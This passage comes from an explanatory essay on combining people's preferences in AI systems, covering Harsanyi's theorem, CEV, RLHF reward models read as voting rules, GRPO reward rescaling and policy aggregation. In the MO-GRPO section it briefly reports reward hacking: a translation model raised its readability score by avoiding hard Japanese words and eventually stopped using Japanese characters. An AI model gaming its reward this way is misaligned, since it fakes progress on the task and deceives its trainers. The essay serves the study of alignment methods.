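Critch and Russell's model requires the parties to list every action and observation in advance, which nobody could do for a robot that will run for years. But the parties can fix the weights without writing out the policy. When v appears, the robot only has to place it on each person's existing scale. For instance, if Ann would be indifferent between x for certain and a lottery with a 10-in-14 chance of v and otherwise y, then v is worth 14 to her. The old weights then apply, and the parties avoid the losses from bargaining case by case. Ben gets nothing this time, but he might have accepted that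 beforehand if he expected as many surprises in his own favour.

The parties have most to gain from lying before they sign. Suppose that in the cake example Ann tells the machine that the chance of rain is 0.5, although she believes it is 0.9. With equal starting weights, the ratio of her weight to Ben's is then 5:1 after rain, which gives her the whole cake, and 5:9 after a dry day, which gives her half. By her real beliefs she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she told the truth. Ben expects 18, which is less than the 20 he would get if the machine always halved the cake. Critch and Russell's theorem rules out this lie by assuming that the parties know each other's beliefs.

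Ann could also interfere later. If the machine relies on a rain sensor, she could spray the sensor with a garden hose to get the cake. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case in which the parties can still influence the system after building it.

A new party is harder to handle than a new option. If Ann's sister Clara moves in, a 1:1 ratio between Ann and Ben doesn't determine what Clara's weight should be. All three have to bargain again, unless the original agreement included a rule for newcomers.

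**Rescaling for each task.** With this method, Ann and Ben have to settle almost nothing at the start, because the robot needs only their preferences about the options available for the current task. It can treat Clara like everyone else, scaling her utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them to the others'.

This openness makes the design easy to exploit. Someone can change the scales by adding dominated options, and can also add parties. If Ben registers a second account with the same preferences, y totals 2 and c totals 1.8 on the original menu, so the robot chooses y, Ben's favourite. The robot would need a way to check that each account belongs to a different person. The robot also treats trivial and serious tasks alike, so Ben's slight preference about the colour of a towel can count as much as Ann's wish to keep her job.

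**Renegotiating** requires Ann and Ben to know only what will happen if they fail to agree, but it gives them a reason to manipulate that outcome. Ann gains if she can improve her own fallback or worsen Ben's, perhaps by changing the robot's password so that it can't work without her. When an unforeseen option appears, they share the benefit or the loss according to their bargaining positions. In the example, Ann gains 1 and Ben loses 0.75. Clara gets a share if she can hold up the agreement, and possibly nothing if she can't. A young child or a future owner of the house couldn't hold it up, so they might get nothing either. If the parties update the weights to match how well off everyone is instead of bargaining, three of them can end up in a cycle.

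### An AI for all of humanity

The question of new parties matters much more when the machine is supposed to act for everyone. The "CEV" in the forum post's title stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The poster applies Harsanyi's theorem to such an AI and concludes that it must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, arguing that any other design risks a choice that is worse for everybody.

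A commenter replied that if someone dislikes a theorem's conclusion, we should ask which premise they reject, and pointed out that the theorem also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, which the post had not stated. If the AI will add up the preferences of everyone alive when it starts running, people have a reason to create others who share their values before then and to kill those who don't. The participants considered counting everyone alive at the time of the discussion, counting everyone who has ever lived, and giving less weight to people who try to cheat. A cut-off date in the past removes this incentive, but it gives people born later no weight of their own, so they depend on how much the people who are counted care about them.

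Someone might also change their own preferences to become a "utility monster", who gets so much utility from resources that the AI gives them nearly everything. The poster replied that the AI could limit the range of everyone's utilities, but accepted that people could also dispute the scale and insist on one biased towards themselves, because no objective standard defines an unbiased one.

The sharpest exchange was about fairness. Suppose one party cares only about turning 90% of the universe into paperclips, and another only about turning 90% into staples. Without the AI, they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. To leave neither worse off in expectation than fighting would, the AI has to prefer a coin toss between paperclips and staples to either result for certain. No expected-utility maximiser can have that preference.

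One proposed solution was to toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner. Critch uses the same method when he lets the machine pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it. A participant objected that the parties have then found a fair outcome themselves, and that the AI doesn't embody their joint preferences. That is true, but it may not matter to the parties, who get the expected utilities they agreed on. A bigger problem is that the loser might predict the result early and would then have a reason to stop the project.

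The poster also tried to drop the premise that the AI maximises expected utility. As in the earlier argument for deciding in advance, the test is what people would want before they know which choice the AI will face. Suppose one person values options A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, and another values them at 4, 1 and 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C. If it always helps the worse-off person, it picks B both times and each person gets 1. If it maximises the sum of their utilities, it picks A in the first case and C in the second, so each person expects 2.

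*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for aggregating preferences in AI, and criticises the approach on practical, political and foundational grounds. One practical difficulty is finding out what people's utilities are.

### Adding up what machines learn about people

Developers of language models usually learn what people want by asking them to compare responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the responses people pick, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* warned that ad hoc ways of combining such feedback could marginalise whole groups.

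Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey the research since then in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They explain that when annotators disagree, the reward model acts as a voting rule. With unlimited data, and if it can give each response any score, the reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, which scores each response by the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

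This score depends on the menu. Suppose Ann ranks the responses x, c, y and Ben ranks them y, c, x. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so all three tie. Now add a paraphrase of y that both people like slightly less than y. The response y wins four of its six comparisons, x and c win three each, and the paraphrase wins two. Ben's favourite comes first because the menu contains a near-copy of it. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this can easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, though a designer must first decide how to measure similarity.

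A reward model can also rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second, because in practice a limited set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons at once. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen for a broad family of training methods. It could not happen with a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities in which every weight is positive.

### Finding the units

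Suppose the developers learn a separate reward function for each person. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia point out in *Policy Aggregation* (2024) that we can't recover the scale of someone's reward function by watching what they do, so the units are as arbitrary as Ann's and Ben's.

Pooling comparisons also hides the scale of each person's utilities. In the standard model, a person who values response A d units more than response B picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose two people would gain 2 units from A and a third would lose 6. They would pick A 88%, 88% and 0.2% of the time, for an average of 59%. The average would also be 59% if all three would gain about 0.36 units, even though A lowers total utility in the first case and raises it in the second.

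According to Halpern and colleagues, a single comparison from each annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but under mild conditions two comparisons from each are enough to identify the mix of preferences. The time people take to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

But these methods still need a common unit, and in the standard model it comes from assuming that everyone is equally prone to error. If Ann answers more consistently than Ben, the model assigns her stronger preferences, though she might just be more careful. The same objection applies to Edgeworth's similar proposal to count the smallest differences in happiness that people can notice.

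*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives another reason to add rewards together. Several reward functions can fit the same data, and only a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added, guarantees the same best policy whichever of them we use. The paper recommends a plain average across users, on the grounds that unequal weights need a strong justification. As with Ann and Ben, though, a plain average treats people equally only if their units are already comparable.

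### Rescaling during training

Some recent training methods rescale rewards for each task. They combine objectives such as accuracy and readability rather than people's preferences, but the arithmetic is the same. Many of them modify group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several responses to the same prompt and learns from how far each one scores above or below the group's average.

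If GRPO simply adds up several rewards, the one that varies most dominates. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese that was both accurate and easy to read. They divided each reward by its standard deviation across the responses to a prompt:

| Method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the original model |
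|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
| GRPO with each reward rescaled | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

Another language model judged which translations were better. With plain GRPO, the model being trained raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. Rescaling prevented this. It is also a good remedy for arbitrary units, because multiplying any of the rewards by 10 doesn't change the result. But it makes the rate at which the model trades accuracy for readability vary from prompt to prompt.

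*GDPO* (2026) also rescales each reward separately within a group. It notes that when GRPO rescales the total reward, a response gets the same credit whether it beats its rival by one point or two.

Rescaling for each prompt works badly when the responses are nearly equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by a very small spread turns tiny differences, many of them noise, into large ones. With scores from a learned reward model, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the responses. Likewise, if Ann hardly cared which response the machine gave, rescaling could make errors in measuring her preferences count as much as a strong preference of Ben's.

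Other designs keep more of the trade-off fixed. *CorrGRPO* (2026) preserves the designer's relative weights and changes only the number by which GRPO divides the total. In one of its examples, a single large-scale reward contributes about 91% of the sum used to compute that number. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions, converts its rewards to a stable scale based on a frozen reference. This doesn't guarantee fixed weights, because the method also adjusts them during training according to how difficult each objective is, how risky mistakes are and how much the rewards overlap.

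### Choosing between policies instead

Alamdari and colleagues avoid units by comparing whole policies. For each person, a policy's score is the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes no better. That score stays the same however we scale the person's rewards. They prove that the average of all possible policies always scores at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone at once, however many people there are. Their preferred rule picks the policy that makes the lowest score among the people as high as possible.

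They tested it on a simulated inspector who could visit only one of five warehouses at a time, for five people who each cared about a different one. Adding up rewards gave a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means everyone does equally well. Their rule reduced this measure of inequality to 0.02. But they had multiplied each person's penalties for accidents by a random number, so the sum was bound to favour some people arbitrarily. If those numbers had reflected how much each person stood to lose, ignoring them would have been a mistake. The fractions also depend on which policies are possible, so a new action can change them even if nobody wants to use it.

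Nash learning from human feedback also works with policies. It looks for a policy with the best chance of beating its strongest rival when a random annotator compares their responses. If the annotators' majority preferences form a cycle, the policy randomises between the responses in that cycle.

Halpern and colleagues compare Nash learning with ordinary reward learning by the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility each method delivers. The worst-case ratio grows as annotators more reliably choose the response they value more. This is because a very reliable annotator makes the same choice whether the difference in value is small or huge, and so reveals less about its size. When annotators are highly reliable, the worst-case ratio for Nash learning is at most about half that for reward learning, and no method that uses one comparison per annotator can do better.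 The result still depends on putting everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, and it assumes that everyone is equally reliable.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions that together account for people's conflicting choices, instead of averaging those choices, and trains a separate language model on each function. A user could then see several answers, or get the one closest to their own views. This works well when different people can have different answers. Ann and Ben, for example, can each get their own summary of a news story. But if they ask whether to sell the house they share, the machine still has to weigh Ann's preferences against Ben's or pick between them at random.
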